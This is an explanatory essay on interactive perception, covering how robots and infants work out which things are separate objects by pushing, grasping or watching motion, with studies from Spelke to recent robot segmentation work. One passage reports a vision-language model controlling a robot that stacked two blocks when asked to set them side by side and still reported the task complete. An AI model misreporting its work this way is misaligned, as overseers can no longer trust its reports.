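# Interactive perception and objects as independently manipulable units

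## Why looking at a scene does not settle how many objects are in it

Interactive perception is perception that uses forceful interaction with the world to get or interpret sensory signals. A robot does this when it shoves a heap of crockery to find out which pieces are separate, and so does a person who shakes a parcel to learn whether anything inside is loose. The term comes from robotics, but developmental psychologists, and later machine learning researchers, have proposed a broader idea, that an object is whatever can move or change while its surroundings stay as they were. If they are right, a push tests for the property that makes something an object, as well as giving a robot a better view.

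### Two Lego blocks

*Interactive Perception* (Bohg, Hausman and colleagues, 2016), a survey of the robotics work, illustrates the difficulty with two Lego blocks on a table, one pressed onto the other. A robot with a stereo camera has to work out how many objects there are and how they are joined. The survey considers the robot in three situations.

In one, the robot can only look. It may change its viewpoint or zoom in, and neither helps much. Extra pictures of a scene in which nothing moves leave both questions open, unless the robot brings a good deal of prior knowledge with it. (A person who glances at the stack says "two" at once, but that person has handled Lego before.)

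Next, somebody lifts the top block while the robot watches. Part of the picture moves and the rest stays still, so the robot can tell the blocks apart and count two. But it is likely to conclude wrongly that a prismatic joint connects them. A prismatic joint lets a part slide along a single line, as a drawer slides in its cabinet, and the block's straight upward path fits that motion even though the blocks are not joined.

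Finally the robot pulls the top block itself. The blocks hold together rigidly at first; then, once the pull is strong enough, the top one comes away and moves freely. The robot has felt this as well as seen it, and it knows what it did, which is what acting adds to watching on the survey's account. It can conclude that there are two objects and that no lasting joint connects them. (A robot too weak to part the blocks would have got no such evidence.)

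This is an illustration, not an experiment, and its assumption from the start that "two" is the right answer is questionable. Before the pull, the blocks behaved as one thing, because a nudge from the side would have moved both. A film of the lift would also be equally consistent with a single brittle block whose top half had just snapped off. The example doesn't explain what makes "two" correct.

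### What colour, texture and outline miss

In computer vision, segmentation means assigning the pixels in a picture to objects. The pixels assigned to one object form a segment. Many segmentation programs learn from still pictures in which human annotators have outlined items from a list of categories, such as cars and trees.

*Discovering and using Spelke segments* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the segments found in an image can fail to match the things that could move separately. Some programs find too many. Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, often marks out the logo on a bottle, the lens of a camera or a shadow, which look distinct but don't normally move separately when pushed. In other cases the count is too low because one segment covers several things that could move apart. Standard collections of labelled pictures also include sky, walls,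 streets and fixed shelves, which people don't push around. To build a test set of 500 images without these faults, Venkatesh and colleagues had to filter an existing collection by hand, removing kitchen sinks and traffic signs as well as sky.

Colour and texture are properties of surfaces. One object can have several colours, and two neighbouring objects can have the same colour, so changes of colour do not reliably mark the boundaries between objects. Outlines are not much more reliable. A label printed on an object has a crisp outline, while the edge between two white plates in a stack may be hard to see.

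*Perceptual influence of elementary three-dimensional geometry* agrees that colour and texture vary too widely to be the main cue for telling objects apart. It also points out that people can usually distinguish the objects in a still scene without seeing anything move, which should concern anyone who wants to define objects by motion. It suggests that people rely on the shape of surfaces in depth, especially places where a convex surface gives way to a concave one, like the fold where a cup meets its saucer. This probably explains much of why people read photographs so easily. But these folds do not determine how many objects there are, since a handle also meets its mug in a fold, and two Lego blocks pressed flush have hardly any fold between them.

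### What moves together

Common fate is the Gestalt principle that people see things that move together as belonging together. *Similarity and Dissimilarity in Perceptual Organization* recounts that Max Wertheimer, a founder of Gestalt psychology, listed it alongside proximity, similarity and good continuation. Adults use many of these cues at once, so it is hard to tell what each contributes. Young infants are more informative because they have not yet learned what most kinds of object look like.

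Spelke (1990), in *Principles of Object Perception*, reviews experiments that she and her colleagues ran on infants. In one, four-month-olds watched a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block until their looking time had fallen by half. The experimenters then removed the block and showed them, in turn, a complete rod and two short pieces with a gap between them. Infants tend to look longer at what seems more different from what they have been seeing. If the visible ends of the rod had moved together, the infants looked longer at the two pieces, so they had apparently perceived the original as one connected object. If the rod had stayed still, they looked equally at both. An even shape and uniform colour made no difference. Infants perceived mismatched ends as connected just as strongly, provided the ends moved together.

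The results for neighbouring objects are directly relevant to the Lego blocks. Three-month-olds treated two touching, motionless objects as a single unit even when the objects differed in colour, texture and shape and their edges did not line up. When one object moved relative to the other while still touching it, the infants treated them as two. Adults who saw the same displays also used colour and form to tell the objects apart.

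This holds for touch as well as vision. In another experiment, four-month-olds held two rings under a cloth, one in each hand, and moved them freely. Some infants held rings joined by a rigid link, and others held rings that moved independently. They then looked at pictures of connected and separate rings, and their looking times suggested that the linked rings had felt like one object and the loose rings like two. None of the infants had touched the space between the rings, so they had to rely on the motion, most of which they produced themselves.

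Spelke (2024) points out in *Précis of What Babies Know* that common fate does not quite describe what the infants do, because they respond to how surfaces move in space rather than how the image moves on the eye. In another version of the rod experiment, the infants sat in a moving chair. They still took the rod's two ends for one object when the rod moved along with the chair, so that its image stayed in the middle of their view. They did not do so when the rod stood still and only its image slid across their view. This matters for machines because a moving camera makes everything in its picture move, including the wall.

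Spelke drew from such results a short list of principles that govern how objects move, though their wording has changed over the years. Venkatesh and colleagues adopt four, called cohesion, continuity, solidity and contact, and Spelke's *Initial knowledge* (1994) gives the compact version. Cohesion means that an object moves as a connected and bounded whole, so lifting a mug by its handle lifts the rest of it too. Continuity means that an object travels along a connected path, so a ball cannot get from one side of a room to the other without crossing the middle. Solidity, which the 1994 paper includes under continuity, means that two objects cannot be in the same place at once. Contact means that objects affect each other's motion if and only if they touch.

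The 1990 paper states cohesion more exactly. Two points on visible surfaces lie on the same object only if a path of connected surface points links them. Relative motion breaks the path if it changes which points are neighbours along a border. A companion principle, boundedness, holds that two points lie on different objects only if no such path links them. Together, the principles give a rule for counting objects. While the Lego blocks sit still, a connected path runs from one to the other, so the rule gives a count of one. The lift breaks that path, and the count becomes two.

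The principles exclude shadows, even though shadows have outlines and move. Van de Walle, Rubenstein and Spelke (1998) note that shadows violate cohesion because they blend when they meet and break up when they pass from one surface to another. Shadows also violate contact because they move with an object that may be some distance away.

Continuity helps infants count things they never see side by side. Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed ten-month-olds a toy duck and a child's shoe that came out from behind a screen one at a time, in alternation. When the screen went up, the infants seemed no more surprised to find one object than two, though other measures showed that they had noticed the difference between a duck and a shoe. When there were two screens with a visible gap that nothing crossed, the infants did look longer at a single object. So they used the continuity of the path, rather than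 the difference in form, to judge how many objects there were.

Spelke acknowledges that her principles do not divide up every scene. They do not separate a horse from its rider, because the two touch and move together, and she supposes that people need some further process there, such as recognising horses and riders as kinds of thing. The Lego blocks present the same problem before the pull. *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents*, a more recent set of experiments, tested the principles of solidity, continuity and contact. It reports that adults and four- to six-year-olds could set these aside after watching a few on-screen events that violated them. The principles therefore seem to be strong default expectations rather than a definition of "object".

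Researchers in machine vision define a Spelke object as a bounded physical thing that moves as a cohesive whole. *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023) describes it as physical stuff that moves together in commonplace physical interactions. It adds that grouping comes in degrees, since two parts of a scene may move together seldom, often or nearly always. This description depends heavily on which interactions count as commonplace, and those differ between a removal firm and a toddler.

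### Moving the camera and moving the scene

Interactive perception is easy to confuse with active perception, an older idea in robotics. Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos (2016), in *Revisiting Active Perception*, trace active perception back to early robot vision. By 1988 Ruzena Bajcsy was describing it as the intelligent control of how a system gathers its data, and in the same year Yiannis Aloimonos and two co-authors called an observer active when it controls the geometry of its own sensors. Active perception in this narrow sense moves only the sensor, as when a robot turns its head or walks round a table. Bohg and colleagues distinguish this from interactive perception, in which the robot exerts force on the environment instead of only changing the settings or position of its sensors.

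Some definitions of active perception also allow the agent to move objects. Bajcsy and colleagues now define an active perceiver as an agent that knows why it wishes to sense, chooses what to perceive, and determines how, when and where to do so. This allows the agent to use its hands. In their example, an agent making a salad cannot find the knife and may move things on the table to uncover it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Active Visual Perception*, explicitly include pushing and grasping, as long as the system chooses them partly for what they will let it see. The narrow sense, which excludes such actions, is more useful for counting objects, because walking round the blocks and pulling on them are both deliberate ways of gathering evidence, but only pulling separates the blocks.

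The survey's definition does not require the robot to supply the force itself, so a robot that watches a person lift the top block is engaged in interactive perception.

### The vocabulary, and three definitions of an object

The lift and the pull are both interventions, which are changes that someone makes to one part of a system from outside to see what else changes. For example, a householder who flips one switch in the fuse box and checks which lights have gone out is intervening on the wiring.

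The interventions open to an agent depend on its action repertoire, the set of actions it can carry out given its body, strength, tools and skills. For example, a person can take the back off a radio with a screwdriver but not without one.

People often intervene to estimate a latent variable, a quantity that affects what they observe but that they don't observe directly. For example, someone looking at a milk carton can't see how much milk is in it, but can estimate the amount fairly well by lifting it. In the Lego example, the latent variable is the number of blocks.

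Variables are identifiable if, under stated assumptions, a learner must recover the true ones up to harmless relabelling, such as swapping which Lego block is called A and which B. Suppose a customer at a café always buys one coffee and one cake, and always pays seven euros. A thousand such receipts would not determine the two prices, since three and four euros fit them as well as two and five. A single receipt for a coffee alone would determine both, assuming prices have not changed. Still pictures of the blocks are like the thousand receipts, because they do not determine how many objects there are. Lifting a block is like buying the coffee alone, and it also requires an assumption, that the lift did not break one object into two.

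With these terms it is possible to state three different answers to what an object is.

The definition closest to Spelke's treats an object as a co-moving unit, a set of parts that keep their arrangement when any one of them moves. By this definition, the Lego stack is one object when pushed gently but two when pulled hard, so anyone using the definition has to say which motions count.

One approach comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and reward. It looks at what the agent can control separately. A controllable factor is a feature of the world that the agent can change, through an action or a policy (a rule for choosing actions), while leaving other features nearly unchanged. If a robot can pull the top block off while holding the bottom one still, the top block's position is a controllable factor for that robot.

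Research on causality defines an independent mechanism, without reference to an agent, as a part of a data-generating or causal process that can change without changing the other parts or carrying information about them. If whatever determines the top block's colour and shape could have been different without affecting the bottom block, there are two mechanisms, even if the blocks are permanently glued together.

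The three coincide for a loose cup on a table, which may be why people seldom notice that they are different. They differ for the glued blocks, and such cases raise two questions. The first is how to interpret ability-relativity, the claim that which objects there are, or which an agent can find, depends on what that agent can do. It might be a claim about the world, or only about how much of the world a given robot can discover. The second, practical question is how a person and a robot can mean the same thing by "the top one" when the person asks the robot to pass it but the robot has never managed to separate the stack.

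## Objects as things that move together: how robots find them by pushing and grasping

The most direct way for a robot to count objects is to treat each co-moving unit, whose parts keep their arrangement as they move, as one object. For rigid things, this means that the distance between any two points stays the same. Equivalently, the same rotation R and shift t take every point x to Rx + t. A plate that spins on the spot passes this test, even though its left and right edges move in opposite directions. A pair of scissors fails it because the hinge lets the blades turn relative to each other.

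The definition covers every way the parts might move, but a robot sees only the results of the pushes it has made, so it can rule out a co-moving unit more easily than it can confirm one. If a single push separates two patches of a scene, they do not belong to one unit, unless the push broke something. Patches that move together may still separate under a harder push or a push from another side, as the Lego blocks do.

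### Guess, move, compare

In the basic procedure, a program picks out a group of pixels that might be one object, and the robot's arm pushes or lifts whatever is there. The program then compares pictures taken before and after the move. If a connected region has changed, the program takes that region's outline as the object's, which may be larger or smaller than the original guess. If nothing has changed, it treats the pixels as background and makes another guess.

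In *Grounding vision through experimental manipulation* (2003), Fitzpatrick and Metta describe a cube sitting on a table of nearly the same colour, with its edges lined up with the table's and a distracting pattern on its faces. Many of the usual rules for separating objects in an image fail on this scene. A person might pick out the cube from its shadow and slight differences in texture, but could still be wrong, since somebody may have glued it to the table. Only poking the cube would settle the matter. Fitzpatrick and Metta evidently define an object as something that moves separately, because by other definitions a cube glued to the table would still be a separate object.

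Their robot, Cog, was a humanoid torso with two arms that could withstand frequent collisions. Before it could learn from a push, its program had to work out which moving thing in view was the robot's own arm. Cog waved the arm back and forth while the program searched the image for motion that reversed at the same instants as the motor commands. Each reversal made a chance match with something else less likely, so the program could ignore a person waving nearby. Once it had identified the arm, anything else that started to move when the arm reached it was a candidate object. In *First Contact*, Fitzpatrick used such pokes to recover an object's extent, whether the robot had poked it on purpose or fumbled a grasp. The moment of impact is especially useful because the program can discount whatever was already moving just before it, which is mostly the arm.

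Kenney, Buckley and Brock (2009), in *Interactive segmentation for manipulation in unstructured environments*, applied the approach to cluttered scenes. They argue that the motion a robot causes reveals how a scene divides into rigidly connected bodies, and that this is the division that matters most for manipulation. This claim about usefulness is weaker than the claim that objects are rigidly connected bodies. A robot about to lift a stapler needs to know which parts will come with it, regardless of how many objects those parts make up.

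*Clearing a Pile of Unknown Objects using Interactive Perception* (Katz, Kazemi and colleagues, 2013) describes a robot that cleared piles of unfamiliar objects. The robot alternated between poking the pile to verify the segments its program had proposed and grasping objects to remove them.

### How much one push proves

In a crowded scene it is rash to accept or reject a guess after one push, because a push on one object often moves its neighbour as well. For this reason van Hoof, Kroemer and Peters (2014), in *Probabilistic Segmentation and Targeted Exploration of Objects in Cluttered Environments*, had their robot keep a probability distribution over segmentations. In principle this is a list of all the ways to divide the scene into objects, with a probability for each. (The list grows very fast. Ten patches allow 115,975 different divisions, so for most real scenes a program has to approximate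 it.)

Suppose the robot sees only two patches and starts with a probability of 0.5 that they belong to one object. If they do, a push moves both with probability 0.9, since the camera sometimes misses part of the motion. If they belong to two objects, a push moves both with probability 0.3, since one object sometimes drags the other. The robot pushes, and both patches move. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of this result, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for one object and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for two. Dividing 0.45 by the total of 0.60 gives a new probability of 0.75 that there is one object. If a second push also moves both patches, the products are 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 and 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, and the probability rises to 0.9.

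A push that moves only one of the patches is stronger evidence. On the same assumptions, and if every push moves at least one patch, this result has a probability of 0.1 if the patches belong to one object and 0.7 if they belong to two. Seeing it once would lower the probability that they belong to one object from 0.5 to 0.125.

The calculation treats each push as independent evidence, but repeated pushes may not be independent. If a box is wedged against its neighbour, ten pushes from the same side will move both ten times, and the program will put the probability of a single object above 0.9999, even though one push from another side might have separated them. The figures of 0.9 and 0.3 also have to be estimated, and they would differ for another robot or a tighter heap.

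The same arithmetic can rank pushes before the robot makes any. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities is one bit. Averaged over its two possible results, the push in the example removes about 0.3 of a bit. In a tight heap, where both patches might move with probability 0.9 if they are one object and 0.8 if they are two, a push removes only about 0.014 of a bit, because nearly the same thing happens either way. A robot with time for only a few pushes should choose the most informative ones. Van Hoof, Kroemer and colleagues (2012) had already framed the problem this way in *Maximally Informative Interaction Learning for Scene Exploration*.

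In the 2014 experiments on a real robot, van Hoof and colleagues found that choosing actions by how much information they were expected to provide let the robot work out the structure of a scene efficiently, and that the method was robust to noise. The robot can also combine motion with features of the still scene, such as colour and shape, and what it learns about those features in one place speeds up its work in similar places. These features can move the starting probability away from 0.5, but the robot still needs to push to confirm or correct it.

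In a related paper, van Hoof, Kroemer and Peters describe such strategies as letting robots ground the definition of "objectness" in their own actions. The probability calculation doesn't require so strong a claim. It assumes that there is a fact about whether the patches are one object or two, and treats the push as evidence about it. If the robot's actions defined the answer, a robot too weak to separate two blocks would be right to call them one object, whereas on the probabilistic account it would not have enough evidence.

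### Fifty thousand grasps

Most of this work used pushes to divide up the scene in front of the robot at the time. Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris (2020), in *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation*, note that the results of interactions can also train a program to make the same judgments by sight. The robot produces the correct answers itself, so no person has to label the training data. Researchers call this self-supervised learning.

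Robots that learn by interacting with objects do not always use the interaction to find them. In *The Curious Robot*, Pinto, Gandhi and colleagues (2016) had a Baxter robot gather more than 130,000 data points by grasping, pushing, poking and viewing things, and used them to train a network's general ability to interpret images. Before each push, their program located the object by subtracting the known appearance of the table, so the push was not used to determine what counted as an object.

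Pathak, Shentu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Instance Segmentation by Interaction*, used a robot's interactions with objects to find the objects' outlines. They wanted a network that could mark out each object in a new picture before the robot touched anything. A Sawyer robot arm worked over a flat wooden arena while four cameras recorded the scene. The arena held four to eight objects at a time, drawn from a training set of 36. The arm made about three moves a minute without human help and more than 50,000 in total, or roughly 280 hours of work. After every 25 moves, it swept its gripper inwards from eight points around the edge to scatter the objects. The researchers occasionally changed the arena's surface.

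Each move was a pick and place, in which the robot lifted an object and dropped it elsewhere. This shifts the object further than a push does, so the difference between the pictures is clearer.

1. The network proposed outlines of possible objects in the current picture. An untrained network would have spent most of its time directing the arm at bare table, so the researchers had first trained it on recordings of a robot pushing things about at random, from which an existing method extracted the moving regions automatically.
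2. The robot chose one outline at random, closed its gripper at the centre of it, and dropped whatever it had caught at a random spot.
3. The cameras took one picture before the grasp, another while the object was off the table, and a third after the drop, each time with the arm out of the way.
4. The program subtracted the first picture from the second within a square of 240 by 240 pixels around the grasp, and kept one connected patch of changed pixels.
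5. If the patch had more than 1,000 pixels, the program counted it as an object and used its shape, called a mask, for training. Otherwise it recorded the spot as background. It then repeated the comparison with the second and third pictures to get another example.

The masks are often wrong. When a grasp fails altogether, the program records a real object as background. When the gripper slips and only nudges the object, the mask covers just part of it. Lifting one object may drag a neighbour along, so one mask covers both. Shadows and lighting changes produce masks where nothing moved.

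Training normally penalises a network for every pixel where its prediction differs from the training mask, which would have taught it to copy these mistakes. Pathak and colleagues replaced that penalty with the robust set loss, which requires only a good overall match. They measure the match by overlap, the number of pixels the two masks share divided by the number that at least one of them covers. Identical masks have an overlap of 1. For each training picture, the procedure shifts the network's prediction towards the noisy mask only until the overlap reaches a set threshold, then trains the network on the result.

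Suppose, in a made-up example, that the arm lifts a cup and drags a spoon with it, leaving a mask with 2,400 pixels of cup and 600 of spoon. A prediction of the cup alone overlaps this mask by 2,400 / 3,000, or 0.8. If the threshold is 0.7, the network can leave out the spoon and still meet it. Since the spoon will not be next to the cup in every grasp, and a network tends to learn what its examples have in common, it will tend to learn the cup without the spoon. This would not separate two things that moved together every time.

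The researchers tested the network on 200 pictures of new objects on new backgrounds, in which they had outlined the objects by hand. They scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a program misses objects or reports false ones. A predicted outline counted as correct if its overlap with a hand-drawn one passed a threshold of 0.3 or, in a stricter test, 0.5. They compared the network with Geodesic Object Proposals, which uses hand-designed visual cues, and with DeepMask, the design they had used for their own network. This version of DeepMask had learned from a million labelled images and then from over 700,000 outlines drawn by people.

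| Method | Average precision at overlap 0.3 | Average precision at overlap 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed cues | 10.9 | 4.1 |
| Hand-designed cues, tuned to the arena | 23.6 | 16.3 |
| Robot's masks, ordinary loss | 41.1 | 16.0 |
| Robot's masks plus 1,470 human-labelled pictures | 43.1 | 21.1 |
| Robot's masks, robust set loss | 45.9 | 22.5 |
| Human outlines (DeepMask) | 44.5 | 34.3 |
| Human outlines (DeepMask), tuned | 61.8 | 47.3 |

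At the lenient threshold, the network trained on the robot's masks scored 1.4 points higher than the untuned DeepMask. That lead was smaller than the standard deviation of the network's score (2.1), and it disappeared once the researchers tuned DeepMask, partly by having it discard duplicate outlines. At the stricter threshold, DeepMask scored much higher with or without tuning. The robot had learned roughly where the objects were, but much less about where their edges were. Pathak and colleagues attribute this to faults in the masks and expect more data to close the gap, since the scores were still rising when the experiment ended.

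They also tried the network on a practical task. The robot saw a picture of a target arrangement and had up to ten moves to reproduce it, starting with one to three objects out of place. It sometimes succeeded but often failed, mostly because it mismatched objects between the two pictures or lost its grip. It still did better than an earlier method that didn't treat objects separately.

Pathak and colleagues explicitly assume that the world contains objects and that pixels that move together belong together, which is the principle of common fate. Their experiment therefore cannot support either assumption. The program labels a region an object because it moved as a whole, so citing the results as evidence that objects are things that move as wholes would be circular. The comparison with hand-drawn outlines is independent of the robot, and it shows that the things a gripper could carry off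 in that arena roughly coincided with the things people outlined. But some agreement was likely, because the researchers had chosen the objects and placed them there loose.

The results also depend on the gripper. Because the program records a failed grasp as background, a bowl too heavy or slippery for the gripper to move would be labeled as part of the table every time the robot tried to grasp it. The robust set loss could not correct this, since the error would be the same in every example.

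### Pushing piles apart, and looking at what the hand holds

When objects lie close together, one push or grasp may move several of them. Singulation addresses this by pushing the objects in a pile apart until each stands alone. Eitel, Hauff and Burgard (2017), in *Learning to Singulate Objects using a Push Proposal Network*, trained a network to estimate the chance that each of many possible pushes would free an object. It learned from 3,456 pushes, most of them in simulation. A trial on the real robot, a two-armed PR2, succeeded if every object ended up at least 3 centimetres from the others. With four unfamiliar objects, a first version of the network succeeded in 17 of 25 trials, compared with 14 for a hand-designed method. With six objects, an improved version succeeded in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 4 for the hand-designed method, and with eight objects it succeeded in 4 of 10. Six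 identical sponges were harder than six different objects, with 10 successes in 20 trials. These rates are rough because the numbers of trials are small. The robot also did not work out for itself what counted as one object, because a person labelled every training push as good or bad, partly by whether it had moved several objects at once.

A robot can also study an object by picking it up and turning it in front of a camera. But while the grip holds, the hand and the object move together, so they count as one object under the co-moving test. To separate them, Florence, Corso and Griffin (2019), in *Robot-Supervised Learning for Object Segmentation*, have the robot photograph its empty gripper in many positions and train a network to recognise it. The robot then uses its joint angles and a depth camera to separate the gripper and whatever it holds from the background, removes the part that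 the network recognises as gripper, and labels the rest as the object. On 600 pictures of 30 held objects, the resulting masks overlapped with human outlines by 27 percentage points more than those of an earlier method. Training a standard segmentation program on such masks raised its average precision on the same objects in ordinary surroundings from 38.1 to 49.8.

*What's This?* (Boerdijk, Sundermeyer and colleagues, 2020) uses neither joint angles nor a depth camera. Its network compares two successive pictures and learns first to mark whatever has moved, then to tell the arm from the object. Its masks overlapped with outlines drawn by people by 83 per cent on average, but by only 48 per cent for a pair of scissors, perhaps because such a thin shape is hard to match from one picture to the next. The robots in both studies could separate the hand from the object because they had also seen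 their hands empty.

### Pushing to answer a question

By the 2020s, segmentation networks trained on large collections of images could outline many unfamiliar objects without a robot's help. In *RISeg*, Qian, Lu and colleagues (2024) write that earlier work on unseen objects used such training, and they return to using the robot's own interactions. In 2025 Venkatesh and colleagues replaced the physical push with a virtual poke, a small motion imposed on one point of an image inside a predictive model.

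Sripada, Guerin and Ghalamzan (2026), in *Zero-shot Interactive Perception*, use pushes and grasps for a different purpose, to answer questions asked in ordinary words, such as "What is under the eraser?" Their system moves objects until it can answer. "Zero-shot" means that it had no training on these particular tasks. Its decisions come from a vision-language model, a network that takes in pictures and text and produces text. The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

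The robot, a Franka Panda arm with a camera on its wrist, first takes a picture. The model either answers the question or names an object that is in the way. A separate program, Grounded SAM, finds the named object and produces a mask of it, which the system uses to draw numbered marks on the picture. It draws six lines for a push, each with a start and end point, or five points for a grasp, four on the object's boundary and one at its centre. The model chooses among these marks, the arm carries out the move, and the camera takes a new picture. The model also receives a memory of earlier pictures and actions each time, which matters for a question like the one about the eraser, since the eraser is no longer there once the robot has moved it. The system stops when the model has an answer or after five rounds.

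Sripada and colleagues ran eight tasks ten times each. The system answered correctly in all ten trials when it had to move a block and read the text beneath it, in nine when it had to uncover a box of paper clips under an eraser, and in six when it had to find a pen drive under a heap of Lego. It did worst at reading the underside of an eraser with objects on both sides, where the robot had to clear space before it could grasp the eraser. It succeeded in two of those ten trials, and in seven when the model was first shown two worked examples. MOKA, an earlier system that chooses its contact points from a fixed grid, failed all ten trials.

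In one task, a strawberry lay in a cup and a leaning book partly blocked the view. A version of the system that could only move its camera answered correctly once in ten trials, and a version that could only push did so eight times. Some of the difference came from the book's shadow, in which the camera-only version failed to recognise the strawberry in six trials. Moving the book removes the shadow as well as clearing the view.

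The choice of model affects the results a good deal. GPT-4 Turbo, an older model from OpenAI, failed every trial of the Lego task. Sripada and colleagues also tested two other companies' models on three of the tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than GPT-4o on all three, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse on one, slightly better on another and equally well on the third. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to how the same design would perform with a current model. Some failures were errors in judging success rather than in movement. When asked to put two wooden blocks side by side in a box, the robot sometimes stacked them, and the model reported the task complete.

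In this system the pushes reveal hidden things, but they do not determine what counts as an object. Grounded SAM produces the mask before the arm moves, and no step compares the mask with what actually moved. If the mask covered both an eraser and a sheet of paper stuck to it, and the paper came loose after a push had moved them together, the robot would not use that fact to redraw the outline. Sripada and colleagues' robot treats a region as an object if it fits the name that the language model supplies, whereas Pathak and colleagues' robot did so if the region moved when the arm lifted it.

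## Watching, acting and imagining: whether the agent must do the moving itself

Pathak and colleagues' robot found objects from motion that its own arm produced. An agent can also get motion with less effort, by watching things fall, roll or be carried by people. A virtual poke uses a model's prediction in place of a real push, so nothing has to move.

Watching, acting and imagining give an agent different evidence about causes. If the agent sees a curtain stir and a toy on the windowsill shift with it, it knows that both moved, but not why. If it pushes the toy itself, it knows when, where and roughly how hard it pushed. A model's prediction about the toy is based on what happened in other scenes that looked like this one, not on pushing this toy.

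### What a push adds

Bohg and colleagues credit forceful interaction with two benefits. One is that it creates signals that would not otherwise exist. A drawer gives no sign of how stiff it is until somebody pulls it and it scrapes, resists and slides. This happens no matter who pulls, though only the puller feels the resistance.

The other benefit is that the same action in the same surroundings produces much the same sensations each time. A robot that knows what it did can therefore predict what it should sense and learn from any difference. Bohg and colleagues describe this regularity as structure in a combined space of sensory data, actions and time. A robot that ignores its actions has to average over everything that might have caused what it saw, so its data look far more variable than they are.

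They illustrate the second benefit with a robot that has to estimate the weight of a sphere on a table. The robot already knows how the sphere's weight, the force of a push and the distance travelled are related. It learns nothing about the weight by looking at the motionless sphere from different angles. If a person pushes the sphere, the robot can easily tell the sphere from the table, but its estimate of the weight remains very uncertain. If the robot pushes the sphere itself, it can work out the weight.

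A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a push delivers an impulse J, which is force multiplied by the time it acts, and sends a sphere of mass m off at speed v = J/m. The table then slows the sphere at a constant rate a, whatever its mass, so it stops after a distance d = v²/2a. If a is 0.5 metres per second squared and the sphere rolls 1 metre, it must have set off at 1 metre per second. A robot that knows it delivered 0.2 newton-seconds can conclude that the sphere has a mass of 200 grams. A robot that watched a person push the sphere sees it travel the same metre, but the sphere could be 200 grams and pushed gently, or 2 kilograms and pushed with ten times the impulse. If the robot knows only that people's pushes range from 0.2 to 2 newton-seconds, it can only narrow the mass to between 200 grams and 2 kilograms.

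Here the robot needs to know how the object was pushed, and doing the pushing itself is only the most convenient way to find out. A spring launcher with a marked setting would work just as well, and Bohg and colleagues allow that a human demonstrator can supply the information.

For counting objects, the second benefit has mattered less. Kenney and colleagues' robot made its own pushes, but its program didn't use the robot's knowledge of those pushes to interpret the resulting motion. Bohg and colleagues classify most robots that divide scenes into objects the same way. Those robots needed the objects to move, but a person could have moved them instead. Van Hoof and colleagues' robot is different because it predicted how informative each push would be before choosing one.

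### Two things on one tray

Watching can mislead when one cause moves several things. When a waiter carries a cup and a jug on a tray, they move the same distance in the same direction, so the principle of common fate groups them as one object. More watching doesn't help, because the cup and jug would move together with a probability close to 1 whether they were joined or separate. By Bayes' rule, seeing this a hundred times doesn't change the probability that they are one object. Pushing only the cup settles the question, because the jug stays behind.

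Statisticians call the tray a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together although neither affects the other. In the notation of causality research, P(jug moves | cup moves) is the probability that the jug moves given that an observer has seen the cup move, which on this tray is 1. P(jug moves | do(cup moves)) is the probability that the jug moves if somebody reaches in and moves the cup, which is close to 0.

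The agent doesn't have to be the one that moves the cup, as long as the cup moves separately from the jug and tray. A customer who lifts the cup off the tray gives everyone watching the evidence they need. Bohg and colleagues count shaking a tray as a forceful interaction that acts on the whole scene, but a robot that tilts the tray gently learns no more about the cup and jug than customers who watch the waiter carry it. A violent shake might separate the cup and jug, since they would probably slide differently.

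Acting still has two practical advantages. A watcher must wait for somebody to lift the cup, while a robot that can act can lift it immediately. The robot also chooses when to act, so some other cause is less likely to have moved both things at that moment. This is why Cog's programmers had it wave its arm back and forth, and why doctors testing a drug assign patients to it at random.

### Kittens, hands and infants

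Three lines of research on animals and people are often cited as evidence that perception depends on action. They measured different things, and only the research on infants concerned where one object ends and another begins.

Bohg and colleagues open their survey with Richard Held and Alan Hein's experiment on kittens that saw daylight only while attached to a carousel. In each pair, one kitten walked, and its movements carried the other round in a basket, so both received the same visual stimulation. Only the walkers went on to show meaningful visually guided behaviour. Held and Hein tested whether each kitten stretched out its paws as they lowered it towards a surface, blinked at an approaching object, and avoided an apparent drop. The passive kittens caught up after about two days of moving freely in the light.

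The passive kittens had trouble using sight to guide their movements. They may have seen as well as the others but lacked practice in acting on what they saw. They may also have paid less attention because they did not control where they went. Richard Walk and colleagues later reported that kittens that could not walk about but had toy cars to watch also learned to avoid the drop. That result favours attention over self-produced movement as the explanation, at least for depth.

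In James Gibson's experiment on shape, people had to find a reference object among a set of irregular solid ones. They chose correctly 49 per cent of the time from a single image, 72 per cent when they saw the objects rotating, and 99 per cent when they could touch and turn the objects themselves. Handling provides touch as well as control over the motion, so the experiment could not separate their effects. Karin Harman, Keith Humphrey and Melvyn Goodale later removed touch from the comparison by having some people turn objects on a computer screen while others watched the same sequences of views. Those who had turned the objects recognised them faster afterwards, so control seems to help somewhat by itself.

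In the experiment that Spelke ran with Philip Kellman, the four-month-olds who perceived a half-hidden rod as connected had only watched its ends move. Infants that age are only beginning to reach for things, so this is good evidence that an observer can perceive an object as a single thing from motion it did not cause. Newborns, however, looked longer at the complete rod in a study by Alan Slater and colleagues, as though they had taken the original for two pieces. Scott Johnson and Richard Aslin later found that two-month-olds could perceive the connected rod if the block hiding its middle was narrow enough. The ability apparently develops in the first weeks of life, well before infants can do much with their hands.

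Amy Needham's work suggests that handling may matter more when nothing in the scene moves. She observed how actively three- to four-month-old infants explored toys by looking at and mouthing them, then showed the infants a cylinder standing against a box. A hand pulled the cylinder, and the box either stayed still or moved with it. The more active explorers looked longer when the box moved, which suggests they had seen the cylinder and box as two objects. The less active explorers showed no such preference. Spelke's review had reported that three-month-olds treat touching, motionless objects as one unit, so Needham may have tested infants just as they were beginning to use colour and shape as well.

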